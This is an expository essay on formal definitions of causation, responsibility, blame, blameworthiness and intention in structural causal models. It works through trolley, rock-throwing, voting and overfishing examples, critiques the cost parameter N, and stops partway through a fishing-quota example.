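# Formal definitions of intention, blameworthiness and moral responsibility in causal models

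## Causal models and the questions they are used to answer

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of the others. Changing an equation shows what would have happened if things had gone differently. Since 2004, computer scientists and philosophers have used such models to define moral notions that people normally leave vague. Chockler and Halpern first defined numerical degrees of a person's responsibility and blame for an outcome in *Responsibility and Blame*. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) later defined blameworthiness and intention in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*.

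The main test case for these definitions is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track in time. A man at a switchboard cannot stop it, but he can pull a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. If he pulls the lever and that person dies, we can ask whether his act caused the death, how blameworthy he is for it, whether he intended it, and whether he is morally responsible for it.

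In conversation, people blur these four questions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner answer them separately: the act caused the death, the agent is fully blameworthy for it, and he did not intend it, because he was trying to save the five. "Fully blameworthy" here means only that he made an otherwise impossible death certain when the alternative would have been no more burdensome for him. They give no verdict on moral responsibility, which they hold involves causation, blameworthiness and intention together, and they offer no formula for combining them.

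### The trolley case as a model

The model needs three variables. A is 1 if the agent pulls the lever and 0 if he doesn't. O1 is 1 if the five people on the main track die and 0 if they live. O2 is 1 if the person on the side track dies and 0 otherwise. There are two equations for the outcomes:

O1 = 1 − A

O2 = A

So the five die if the agent does nothing, and the one dies if he pulls. A background variable sets A and stands for whatever made the agent act as he did, which the model does not describe. Background variables are called exogenous, and all others endogenous. A context is an assignment of values to the background variables. Given a context, solving the equations in order gives the value of every other variable, provided the model has no feedback loops. These authors consider only such models. In the context where the agent pulls, A = 1, O1 = 0 and O2 = 1.

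An intervention sets a variable to a value by overriding that variable's equation and leaving the other equations unchanged. Setting A to 0 gives O1 = 1 and O2 = 0, so if he had not pulled, five people would have died and one would have lived. The claim that the five would have died is usually written [A ← 0](O1 = 1).

Interventions can also change variables further down the chain. If an intervention sets O2 to 0 while A stays at 1, the agent pulls the lever, the five live, and the person on the side track survives as well. In the equation O2 = A, A determines O2 and not the reverse, so saving that person doesn't change A. Whether the agent would still have pulled the lever in this scenario is a good guide to his purpose in pulling it, and the formal definitions of intention build on this idea.

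### When one event causes another

An actual cause is an event that caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion. The claim that thirty years of heavy smoking gave David cancer last year is about an actual cause, whereas "smoking causes lung cancer" describes a general tendency. Under the law's simple "but-for" test, an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Pulling the lever passes this test because if A is set to 0, nobody dies on the side track.

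The test fails when there is a backup. Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and shatters it. Billy is waiting with a rock of his own, and he would have thrown it, and hit, if Suzy had not. Write ST for "Suzy throws", BT for "Billy throws" and BS for "the bottle shatters":

BT = 1 − ST

BS = ST or BT

In the actual context, Suzy throws (ST = 1), Billy does not (BT = 0), and the bottle shatters (BS = 1). If ST is set to 0 instead, Billy's equation makes BT = 1 and the bottle still shatters. By the but-for test, Suzy's throw therefore did not cause the shattering, even though hers was the only rock thrown.

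Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a more elaborate test in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then simplified it into what is now the modified HP definition. An event X = x (X may be one variable or several) is an actual cause of an outcome φ, in a given model and context, if it meets three conditions:

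- AC1: X = x and φ both actually happened.
- AC2: There is some set W of other variables, and some alternative value x′ for X, such that φ would not have happened if X had been x′ while the variables in W kept the values they actually had.
- AC3: X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

AC1 requires that the cause and the effect both actually occurred. AC3 excludes causes with unnecessary parts. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. AC2 is the but-for test, except that it allows a set of variables W to be held fixed at their actual values. When W is empty, AC2 is the same as the but-for test, so every but-for cause satisfies AC2.

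For Suzy, W can contain BT, whose actual value is 0. If ST is set to 0 while BT is held at 0, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. Someone prosecuting her would likewise say that what Billy would have done doesn't matter, because he didn't throw.

A harder version has both of them throw, with Suzy's rock arriving first. A model with only ST, BT and BS cannot express who was first. In that model neither throw passes AC2 alone, because the other one still breaks the bottle, and only the two throws jointly count as a cause. (Halpern would call each throw "part of a cause", a fair description had the rocks landed together.) The remedy is to add two variables, SH for "Suzy's rock hits" and BH for "Billy's rock hits an intact bottle":

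SH = ST

BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0; otherwise BH = 0

BS = SH or BH

If BH is held at its actual value of 0 and ST is set to 0, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock still hits without it, whichever variables are held at their actual values.

This argument relies on a strange situation in which Billy, a perfect shot, throws at an intact bottle with nothing in the way and misses. Chockler and Halpern, working with the 2001 version of the test, had already remarked that this situation may be unreasonable to consider. The verdict also depends on which variables the modeller includes, as do the results of every definition that uses the test.

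Halpern simplified AC2 by no longer allowing other variables to be set to values they did not actually have. The older versions allowed this under certain restrictions, which produced some spurious causes. Suppose an assassin decides against poisoning a man's coffee, but a bodyguard has put in an antidote anyway. The older versions count the antidote as a cause of the man's survival, since it would have saved him had there been poison. Under the modified definition, the antidote alone is not a cause, because the coffee contained no poison and AC2 does not allow us to suppose that it did.

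All three versions fail if the story is changed slightly so that the assassin puts in the poison only because the antidote is already there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. If the poison is held fixed and the antidote removed, the man dies, so all three versions count the antidote as a cause of his survival. Most people would say that the bodyguard merely cancelled a danger that his own act had set off. Halpern concedes the point and also takes into account which situations are normal. He writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition of causation is the right one, and that the most one can do is show that a definition is useful.

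This does not necessarily invalidate the definitions of blameworthiness and intention. The shorter conference version of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's paper omits the HP definition and lists several others that could replace it. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) replaces it with a rival test called CNESS.

### What the agent believed

Whether one event caused another depends only on the true model and the true context. Someone deciding whether to act may be unsure of both. A doctor may not know whether a patient has high blood pressure, which is uncertainty about the context, or whether a drug harms people who have it, which is uncertainty about the model's equations. Chockler and Halpern represent both kinds of uncertainty with a probability distribution over pairs of models and contexts.

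Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add the agent's preferences. They define a world as a complete assignment of values to the endogenous variables, and a utility function **u** gives each world a number. The agent's epistemic state is the triple (Pr, K, **u**), where K is the set of model–context pairs the agent considers possible and Pr gives the probability of each pair before the agent acts.

To see it at work, let the man at the switchboard be 90 per cent sure that the lever works and 10 per cent sure that someone has disconnected it. (The figures are invented.) If it works, the equations are the ones above. If not, O1 = 1 and O2 = 0 whatever he does. Let each death count as −1. The expected utility of an action is the utility of the world it would lead to in each case, weighted by the probability of that case:

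Pull: 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−5) = −1.4

Do nothing: 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × (−5) = −5

Pulling the lever is better, and would be at any probability of its working above zero, since a useless pull has no downside here. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that agents maximise expected utility, which lets them calculate what an agent would have done in circumstances that never arose.

Other definitions do not use a utility function. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) treats the cost of an action as a separate input, and Beckers defines responsibility without costs.

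The formulas work with any epistemic state, so whoever applies them must choose which one to use. Suppose a patient with high blood pressure dies from the side effects of a drug. If the doctor had no idea that the drug was dangerous, the degree of blame is zero relative to the doctor's own beliefs. But if the danger was well documented, the degree of blame is high relative to what the doctor should have known after reading the literature and checking the patient's blood pressure. Chockler and Halpern also consider what the doctor believes after the death, and note that different legal theories have treated each of the three epistemic states as relevant. In court, much of the argument would be about which one to use.

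### Before and after the fact

Suppose the lever turns out to be disconnected. The agent pulls it, the five die, and the person on the side track is unharmed, so the pull caused none of this. But before acting, the agent believed that person had a 0.9 chance of dying if he pulled the lever and no chance if he left it alone. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define his blameworthiness for that person's death in terms of these two probabilities, so it is the same whether or not the lever works. They therefore call causation purely retrospective, a judgment about what happened, and blameworthiness purely prospective, a judgment based on what the agent believed before acting.

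Questions about intention can be retrospective or prospective. Whether someone intended an action, as opposed to doing it by accident, is retrospective because the question only arises for actions that took place. Whether someone intended to bring about an outcome by acting is prospective.

Chockler and Halpern use a firing squad to show how responsibility and blame can differ. Ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle holds live bullets, the others hold blanks, and nobody knows which is which. Under Chockler and Halpern's definitions, the marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0, while all ten have degree of blame 1/10. A marksman who was wrongly certain that he had blanks could have responsibility 1 and blame 0.

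People seem to make some distinction of this kind in their ordinary moral judgments. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite 2008 work by the psychologist Fiery Cushman, who found that people judge how wrong an act was largely by the agent's state of mind, but give weight to the harm caused when they decide on punishment.

### Why a machine should be able to compute them

An autonomous system choosing what to do can use only the prospective judgments, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect such systems to rely mainly on blameworthiness. That expectation was a large part of the motive for developing the definitions. They argue that AI agents that act for people, or among them, will need some way to evaluate moral responsibility. Friedenberg and Halpern add that courts will have to assign responsibility when such systems do harm. Beckers turns the two purposes into requirements. A definition should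 apply to the decisions of AI systems, so it must require very little agency, and the systems should be able to use it themselves, so it must be in a language that a programmer can implement.

The need for a definition of intention was more immediate. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that machine-learning researchers tend to avoid the word. One group had written of a system acting "as if" it were pursuing an incentive, and another had defined lying by language models without mentioning intent, arguing that intent had not been clearly defined for such models. Ward and colleagues wanted a definition that could be tested against a system's behaviour. They also distinguish between using a causal model to represent the agent's view of the world and using it to represent the world itself, and find the second more useful to an observer who has only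 behavioural evidence.

### The same words for different things

Papers in this field share most of their mathematics but little of their vocabulary. "Blame" and "blameworthiness", for example, are different quantities, so they can have different values for the same act without either definition being mistaken. In one version of the earlier example, Suzy throws knowing that Billy would break the bottle if she didn't. Chockler and Halpern's definitions give her responsibility 1 and blame 1 for the broken bottle, because the outcome depends on her throw when Billy's actual inaction is held fixed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition gives her blameworthiness 0, because the bottle was certain to break whatever she did.

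Another group of papers starts from the principle of alternative possibilities, the old philosophical idea that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) uses this principle to define blameworthiness for groups of players who each make a single move. *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov, 2018) adds the requirement that the agent knew how to prevent the outcome. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) calls the definition based on alternative possibilities "counterfactual responsibility", so the terminology was still changing in 2025.

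| Authors | Term | What they mean by it |
|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern | responsibility | 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the agent; 0 if the agent's act was not a cause |
| Chockler and Halpern | blame | the expected value of that number, given what the agent believed before acting |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | blameworthiness | how much the action raised the probability of the outcome over an alternative, reduced if the alternative was costly |
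| Friedenberg and Halpern | blameworthiness | a similar quantity for a group, which they then divide among its members |
| Naumov and Tao | blameworthiness | the outcome happened and the agent or group could have prevented it |
| Naumov | blameworthiness | the outcome happened and the agent or group knew how to prevent it |
| Beckers | responsibility | the agent had control of the action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed that another action could have avoided responsibility for it |

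Beckers treats responsibility as weaker than blame or praise and prior to both. An agent must be responsible for an outcome to be blameworthy for it, but can also be responsible for something harmless. Chockler and Halpern's "responsibility" is even further from the moral notion. They say that they deliberately left out intentions and alternative actions, and that a moral judgment needs both. Their example is Truman, who was unquestionably partly responsible, in their sense, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Whether he did wrong depends on what else he could have done and what would have followed.

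## Degree of blameworthiness: what difference the agent could have made, and at what cost

Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility does not take Truman's other options into account. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make the agent's options central to blameworthiness, which they measure as a number between 0 and 1. The number depends on how much difference a better option would have made and how much more it would have cost the agent.

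### The difference in probability

Take an agent who did a and could have done a′, and call the bad outcome φ. The difference his choice made is

δ(a, a′, φ) = max(0, Pr([A ← a]φ) − Pr([A ← a′]φ))

Pr([A ← a]φ) is the total probability of the model–context pairs in which φ would happen if the agent did a. So δ is the amount by which a raises the probability of φ compared with a′. If a′ would have made φ at least as likely, δ is 0.

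Suppose six strangers will die if an agent leaves a lever alone. If he pulls it, five will still die, but the sixth person's risk of death falls from 1 to 0.2. Pulling costs him nothing, but he leaves the lever alone. For the sixth death, δ is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is also his degree of blameworthiness because there are no costs. For the other five deaths, δ is 1 − 1 = 0, so he isn't blameworthy for them, even though pulling was the better option. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to a prosecutor deciding what to charge a defendant with.

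The outcome can also be compound. In the same story, the agent's blameworthiness is 0.8 for "all six die" and 0 for "at least five die". The definition gives no score for the act as a whole, and adding the scores for different outcomes would count some deaths twice.

An agent who is certain that φ will happen whatever he does has degree of blameworthiness 0 for φ, as Suzy did when she knew that Billy would break the bottle anyway. The same is true of a fisherman who is sure that the others will overfish anyway, and of the killer in an example by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, if he is sure that someone would otherwise have made him kill.

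These probabilities are about interventions, so frequencies in observed records can be misleading estimates of them. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, the patients who take it will die more often even if the drug is harmless. Hammond and Belle (2018), in *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, built a program that learns the probabilities from data and computes blameworthiness from them. To infer the effects of interventions from observed frequencies, they had to assume that the recorded context includes everything that directly influenced the decision. On a synthetic lung-cancer dataset, their program gave the decision to skip a risky surgical test a blameworthiness score of 0 for a death during diagnosis, because doing the test would only have made that death more likely.

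### The cost of doing better

Bob could have saved Tom by giving up his own life, but he did nothing and Tom died. Here δ is 1, its maximum, but we don't normally blame people for not sacrificing their lives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore include the cost of each act, which may be effort, time, emotional strain or, as here, death.

To calculate it, the modeller picks out some "action-cost variables", such as whether Bob dies. For each model–context pair, take the utility of the world as it stands, and subtract the utility of the same world with the action-cost variables set to the values that act a would give them. The cost c(a) is the average of these differences, weighted by probability. Because the calculation sets only the action-cost variables, Bob's death counts as a cost of saving Tom, and Tom's survival does not cancel it out. (The conference version of the paper has a cruder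 definition. There Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take the size of the utility of the whole resulting world, without averaging over what the agent thinks possible.)

The degree of blameworthiness of a for φ, relative to the alternative a′, is then

db(a, a′, φ) = δ(a, a′, φ) × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

The modeller chooses N, which must be larger than the cost of any available act. The fraction is the mitigation factor. If a′ would have cost no more than a, the fraction is 1 and the agent gets no mitigation. Otherwise, each unit of extra cost lowers the fraction by 1/N. The overall degree of blameworthiness of a for φ is the largest value of db across all alternatives.

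The definition given here follows the paper's formula, not the explanation printed below it. In both versions of the paper, the explanation swaps c(a) and c(a′) and at one point changes the minus sign to a plus, so that "mitigation" would increase blame. Friedenberg and Halpern later restated the definition with the signs used here.

Suppose Bob's death has a cost of 90 and doing nothing has a cost of 0. With N = 100, his blameworthiness for Tom's death is 1 × (100 − 90)/100 = 0.1. With N = 1000, it is 1 × (1000 − 90)/1000 = 0.91. As N grows, the mitigation factor approaches 1, so cost has less and less effect on his blameworthiness.

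### Whose probabilities count

Suppose a man drinks several bottles of beer, drives home and runs over a pedestrian. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner refuse to judge him by his own probabilities, which would make him almost blameless if he honestly believed that he was safe to drive. They also reject the doctor's own probabilities in a case much like Chockler and Halpern's, where a patient dies from a drug that the doctor honestly thought harmless. This doctor had received literature warning of the danger but was too lazy to read it, so they would use the probabilities he would have had if he had read it.

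Suppose the doctor believed the drug added nothing to the patient's risk of death, but the literature put the added risk at 0.3. If withholding the drug would have cost no more than giving it, his degree of blameworthiness is 0 by his own beliefs and 0.3 by the beliefs he should have had.

Friedenberg and Halpern allow both the probabilities and the costs to be society's estimates rather than the agent's. This seems necessary, because otherwise a man who finds paying for a taxi unbearable would be less blameworthy for driving drunk.

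But deciding what the doctor should have believed requires a standard from outside the model. The standard must specify which evidence he should have examined, how much effort he should have put into it, and what he should have concluded. A doctor's standard comes from his profession, and a driver's comes from the law or from common knowledge about alcohol.

We can avoid the outside standard by assessing an earlier decision, but only if the agent had the right belief when he made it. Suppose we assess the doctor's choice not to read the literature. If he thought there was a 2 per cent chance that not reading would lead to a patient's death, his degree of blameworthiness for that choice is about 0.02. If it never crossed his mind that the literature might contain anything important, it is 0 again, even though that is just the sort of carelessness we wanted to blame him for. The approach works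 better for the driver, who probably knew before his first beer how beer affects drivers.

The same choice between the agent's own probabilities and a reasonable person's arises in law. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) describes two ways of assigning responsibility when AI agents do harm. Models based on intention and culpability require "actual knowledge and awareness of the particular facts", while models based on risk and negligence depend on whether the consequence was reasonably foreseeable. The agent's own probabilities suit the culpability models, and a reasonable person's suit the negligence models.

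The drunk driver remains a difficulty even with the right probabilities, because most drunken journeys kill nobody. If a sober, well-informed person would put the added risk of a death at 1 in 1,000, the driver's blameworthiness for the death is at most 0.001, a hundredth of Bob's when N = 100. Few people would judge the driver less blameworthy than Bob. δ measures how much an act raised a risk, but an act that raises a risk only a little can still be badly reckless if there was no good reason to run the risk at all.

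### Why praise is not blame in reverse

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that the same formula does not measure praiseworthiness when φ is a good outcome. Suppose that Bob does nothing and Tom lives. Bob could have shot Tom, so δ is 1 for Tom's survival, and with no costs involved the formula would give Bob the maximum degree of praiseworthiness for not murdering him.

They therefore measure praise against a single default act, the standard or expected thing to do, which is often doing nothing. Bob did the default, so his δ is 0. A lifeguard's default would presumably be to go into the water, so she would earn no praise for merely doing that, though a passer-by might.

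An agent deserves more praise for a costly act, as when someone risks his life, just as he deserves less blame for not taking a costly alternative. But effort shouldn't add to praise if it was unnecessary or if the agent made it for some other purpose. So the definition uses the cost of the least costly act that would have been at least as effective as the one the agent chose.

The last difference between praiseworthiness and blameworthiness is that only praiseworthiness requires intention. Someone who brings about a good outcome without intending it has a praiseworthiness of 0, however large the difference he made. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner remark that we may well blame people for outcomes they did not intend.

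The full version of the paper combines these ideas in a formula that does not work as printed. Write δ for the difference over the default act a₀, let M play the part that N plays for blame, and let a′ be the cheapest act at least as effective as a. For an intended outcome, praiseworthiness is

δ + max(0, (1 − δ) × (M − c(a₀) + c(a′)) / M)

Suppose a passer-by wades into a river and raises a drowning child's chance of survival from 0 to 0.6. The default is to stand on the bank at no cost, wading in costs 50, no less costly act would have worked as well, and M = 100. The formula was introduced to keep praise from exceeding 1, but here it gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.2. If wading in had cost nothing, the formula would give 1, so an effortless act with a modest chance of success would earn full praise.

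The numerator was probably meant to be c(a′) − c(a₀), without the M. The passer-by then gets 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and an effortless rescue with the same chance of success gets 0.6. If throwing a rope would have worked just as well at a cost of 5, the passer-by gets only 0.62 for wading in.

### Is N arbitrary?

Bob's score went from 0.1 to 0.91 because we changed N, which doesn't describe Bob, Tom or what happened. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the size of the reduction for cost "somewhat subjective" and expect N to vary with the situation. Friedenberg and Halpern leave open how to choose it, but suggest that we might use the agent's own value or one that society finds more reasonable. Hammond and Belle set N to 1 for most of their calculations and to 0.762 for one.

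Part of this objection has an answer. N makes no difference when δ is 0 or when the better act would have cost no more, as is true of many cases of wrongdoing. If one agent could have made a bigger difference than another at a lower extra cost, he is more blameworthy for any permitted value of N that we apply to both. N affects the ranking only when the agent who could have made the bigger difference would also have faced the higher extra cost. In those cases, N represents how much sacrifice we expect of people, and a definition that left this out would have to treat Bob like someone who could have saved Tom with a phone call.

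N can also be interpreted as the sacrifice that would excuse the agent completely, since each unit of extra cost lowers the mitigation factor by 1/N. One could estimate N from people's judgments. Friedenberg and Halpern regard their definitions as both descriptive and prescriptive, and this estimate would serve the descriptive purpose. We would learn from it what sacrifices people expect, but not whether they are right to expect them.

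The requirement that N exceed the cost of every available act is harder to defend. It means that no available sacrifice, not even death, is a complete excuse. It also lets irrelevant options affect the score. Suppose that Bob could also have ruined himself and his whole family, at a cost of 500, without helping Tom. N must now be more than 500, so Bob's blameworthiness for doing nothing rises to more than (500 − 90)/500 = 0.82, eight times what it was without this option.

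As Hammond and Belle note, the requirement is there to prevent negative blame. We could prevent it more simply by setting the mitigation factor to 0 whenever the extra cost exceeds N. Then N could be 80, and Bob would get 0 blame.

### Who decides what counts as a cost

The modeller also chooses the action-cost variables, so two models of the same events can give different degrees of blameworthiness. When the man in the ordinary trolley problem leaves the lever alone and the five die, his blameworthiness for their deaths is 1 if the only cost of pulling the lever is the effort, which is negligible. It is 0.5 if the death on the side track counts as a cost of 1 and N = 2.

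Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner limit this freedom with two conditions. Setting the action-cost variables to the values an act would give them must never make the world better, and leaving some of those variables out must never increase the act's calculated cost. These conditions keep an act's benefits out of its cost, but they don't determine which of its burdens to include.

Hammond and Belle remove the choice of which outcomes to count as costs by counting all of them. In their program, the cost of an act is the negative of its expected utility. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the man who pulls the lever fully blameworthy for the one death. If all deaths count as costs, leaving the lever alone has a cost of 5 and pulling it has a cost of 1, so with N = 6 his blameworthiness falls to (6 − 4)/6, or about 0.33. Many people would prefer that answer, but it mixes how far he is to blame for this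 death with whether he acted for the best.

The program also needs utilities. For their trolley problems, Hammond and Belle asked people what they would do in 30 scenarios and inferred the value of each life from their choices. In one calculation, a hundred people are on the main track, and the agent can't tell whether the people on the side track are strangers or his family. When the chance that they are his family rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the blame for doing nothing and letting the hundred die falls from 0.153 to 0.110. The respondents' attachment to their families therefore reduces the agent's blame. Perhaps it should, but we can't establish that from their choices.

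Halpern had already accepted this sort of dependence for causation. He wrote in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) that there is not necessarily a "right" model, and that the definition does not specify what makes one model better than another. One defence of the approach is that two people who reach different scores can find the variable they disagree about and argue over it. This helps when both can see the model, but it gives little protection against someone who builds a model alone and wants a low score.

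### Blame for not being a hero

Because the definition takes the largest value over all alternatives, it may compare the agent's act with one that only an exceptionally selfless person would choose. Suppose Bob has a third option, calling for help, which costs 5 and lowers Tom's risk of death from 1 to 0.7. His options now compare as follows.

| What Bob did | What he could have done | δ | Extra cost | N = 100 | N = 1000 |
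|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | call for help | 0.3 | 5 | 0.285 | 0.299 |
| nothing | give up his life | 1 | 90 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| called for help | give up his life | 0.7 | 85 | 0.105 | 0.641 |

With N = 100, the definition works well. If Bob does nothing, the largest value is 0.285, for his failure to call for help, which is what we would blame him for. With N = 1000, the largest value is for his failure to die. Worse, if Bob calls for help, which is all that most people would ask of him, he is still blameworthy to degree 0.641 if Tom dies.

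This happened in Hammond and Belle's experiment. Their agent could do nothing, flip a switch that worked 60 per cent of the time, push someone in front of the train, which worked 80 per cent of the time, or jump in front of it himself and save everyone else for certain. With five people on the main track and one on the side track, flipping the switch got a blameworthiness score of 0 for the five deaths when compared with doing nothing, and 0.307 when compared with all the alternatives. Pushing someone can't account for the higher score, since by the stated odds it would have lowered the risk to the five by only 0.2. The score comes from the agent's failure to sacrifice himself, as Hammond and Belle acknowledge in a footnote.

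One reply is to choose N so that heroic acts have little weight, as N = 100 did for Bob. Another is to specify the alternative act. Since db(a, a′, φ) already compares a with one particular a′, someone who thinks Bob only had to call for help can use that comparison and ignore the maximum. Both replies work arithmetically, but they require us to know already how much Bob ought to have done.

The problem is clearer if we replace Bob with Tom's bodyguard, who also could have saved Tom only by dying. His δ and costs are the same as Bob's in the original story, so with the same N his degree of blameworthiness is also 0.1. Most of us would blame him more than Bob, because protecting Tom was his job. In the Path Model of Blame, a psychological theory by Malle and colleagues that *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) draws on, blame for an unintended outcome depends on both the agent's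 obligation to prevent it and his capacity to do so. The formula measures capacity with δ but has no term for obligation.

The mitigation factor treats cost as a partial excuse. Brink and Nelkin (2024) describe blame and excuse as inversely related, because an excuse makes blame inappropriate. Treating cost as an excuse fits the bodyguard, who failed in his duty and can plead that doing it would have killed him, but not Bob, who arguably had no duty to die for Tom and so has nothing to excuse.

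Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could reply that N varies with the situation, so the modeller may give the bodyguard an N of 1000 and Bob an N of 100. This puts the two men in the right order, but only because the modeller has already decided what each owed Tom and chosen N to match. For praise, the default act similarly represents what we expect of the agent. If blame had a default too, Bob would get no blame as long as we expected no more of him than to do nothing. The bodyguard's default would be to save Tom, but his degree of blame would still be only 0.1 at N = 100, so the modeller would have to raise his N as well.

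## Dividing responsibility and blame among several agents

Bob was the only person who could have saved Tom, but many outcomes depend on several people, and sometimes none of them could have changed the outcome alone. If Mr. B beats Mr. G 11–0 in a vote, no single voter could have changed the result by switching sides, so by the but-for test, nobody's vote caused his victory.

Chockler and Halpern count a vote as a cause of the outcome if it would have been decisive had some of the other votes been different. They define the vote's degree of responsibility as 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other votes that would have had to change to make it decisive.

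### Votes and rocks

In a 6–5 vote, each of the six majority voters could have reversed the result alone, so k = 0 and each has degree of responsibility 1. In the 11–0 vote, five of the other ten voters have to switch, making it 6–5, before a given voter becomes decisive, so k = 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. In a 1001–0 vote, each would have degree 1/501. Anyone who voted for the loser has degree 0, because that vote didn't cause the victory.

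This calculation uses the 2001 version of the causal test. Under the modified HP definition, we can't suppose that five people switched their votes when they didn't. Any six of the eleven votes then jointly cause the victory, and a single vote is only part of a cause. Dividing 1 by the number of votes in the smallest such cause still gives 1/6.

The degree 1/(1 + k) measures how close an agent's act came to being decisive, and Chockler and Halpern remark that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. Since it isn't a share of a total, the degrees need not sum to 1. They sum to 6 in the 6–5 vote and to 11/6 in the 11–0 vote. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit the bottle at the same moment, each thrower has degree 1/2 when one rock was enough to break it and degree 1 when it took both.

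American tort law often doesn't divide liability by degrees either. Suppose the bottle belonged to Ned and was worth $100. If liability were divided by degrees of 1/2, Suzy and Billy might owe him $50 each, but under joint and several liability, Ned can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy is broke. Friedenberg and Halpern suggest that degrees of blameworthiness would matter later, when Suzy tries to recover some of the money from Billy.

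For some purposes, the number of changes is the right measure. If an engineer finds that three components each have a degree of responsibility of 1/3 for keeping a system running, she knows that the system can survive the failure of any two of them.

The degree of responsibility is a cruder measure when applied to people. An 11–0 vote gives each voter 1/6 whether the other ten were wavering or would never have changed their minds. A voter who ticked the wrong box or voted under threat also gets 1/6, since the degree ignores utility and intention. The degree can also change when the votes stay the same, because k counts variables rather than people. Suppose five of the eleven vote as a party whip tells them, and the model has a variable for the whip's instruction. Changing that one variable switches five votes, so each of the other six voters now has degree 1/2.

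### Expected responsibility

Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as his average degree of responsibility across the situations he considers possible before acting, weighted by the probabilities he assigns them. In the firing squad with one live rifle among ten, a marksman who assigns probability p to his rifle being the live one has degree of blame p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, which is 1/10 if he thinks all ten rifles are equally likely to be live. The ten degrees of blame sum to 1 only if the marksmen's probabilities do. If each marksman were certain that his rifle was the live one, the degrees of blame would sum to 10.

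The responsibilities being averaged can also be fractions. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy is about to throw a rock at a bottle and thinks four situations equally likely: the bottle is already broken (responsibility 0), Billy's rock will land together with hers (1/2), hers will land first (1), or Billy won't throw (1). Her degree of blame is the average, 5/8.

Degree of blame takes account of uncertainty about what the others will do, but within each situation it counts changes regardless of how likely they were. A voter who is certain that the vote will be 11–0 has a degree of blame of 1/6 for the result, even though he is certain that his vote makes no difference to it. His blameworthiness is 0 under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition.

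### Many hands

A blameworthiness score of 0 seems reasonable for one voter, but it is troubling when everyone in a group gets it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a group of fishermen whose fish stocks will collapse if more than a few of them overfish. They all overfish, and the stocks collapse. If each was justifiably confident that the others would overfish, each has very little blameworthiness. With N fishermen who caught about the same amount, each one's score can be far below the 1/N we might have expected.

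In an example from Friedenberg and Halpern, a hundred fishermen live by a lake, and all the fish will die if at least ten overfish. Suppose one fisherman thinks that each of the other 99 has an independent 0.2 chance of overfishing. His choice matters only if exactly nine of them overfish, which has a probability of about 0.0017. That probability is his degree of blameworthiness, about a sixth of 1/100, even if he would have lost nothing by restraining himself. If he puts the others' chance of overfishing at 0.5, his degree of blameworthiness is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

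For the drunk driver, the remedy was to replace his beliefs with more reasonable ones. That doesn't work here, because the fishermen's beliefs were reasonable and their predictions came true.

This is an example of the problem of many hands, in which a group is clearly responsible for an outcome but it is hard to say how responsible each member is. Friedenberg and Halpern trace the name to Thompson (1980). Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest treating the fishermen as a single agent. That agent could have fished less, so its degree of blameworthiness is close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think Chockler and Halpern's degrees might help divide this blame among the members, but leave the question to further research.

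The degrees would at least need rescaling, because their total varies. If all 100 overfish, 90 others must stop before any one fisherman becomes decisive, so each has responsibility 1/91, and the total is about 1.1. If only ten overfish, each has responsibility 1, and the total is 10.

The methods are easier to compare on a smaller lake, where Anna, Ben and Cara each have a fishing quota. Anna exceeds hers by two tonnes, and Ben and Cara exceed theirs by one tonne each, for a total excess of four tonnes. The stock collapses if the total excess is more than two tonnes. Each knew that the others would overfish, and we assume for now that they would lose nothing by fishing less. If Anna had kept to her quota, the excess would have been two tonnes and the stock would have survived, so her blameworthiness is 1. If only Ben had kept to his, the excess would still have been three tonnes, so his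 blameworthiness is 0, and the same is true of Cara. But the stock would have survived if Ben and Cara had both kept to their quotas.

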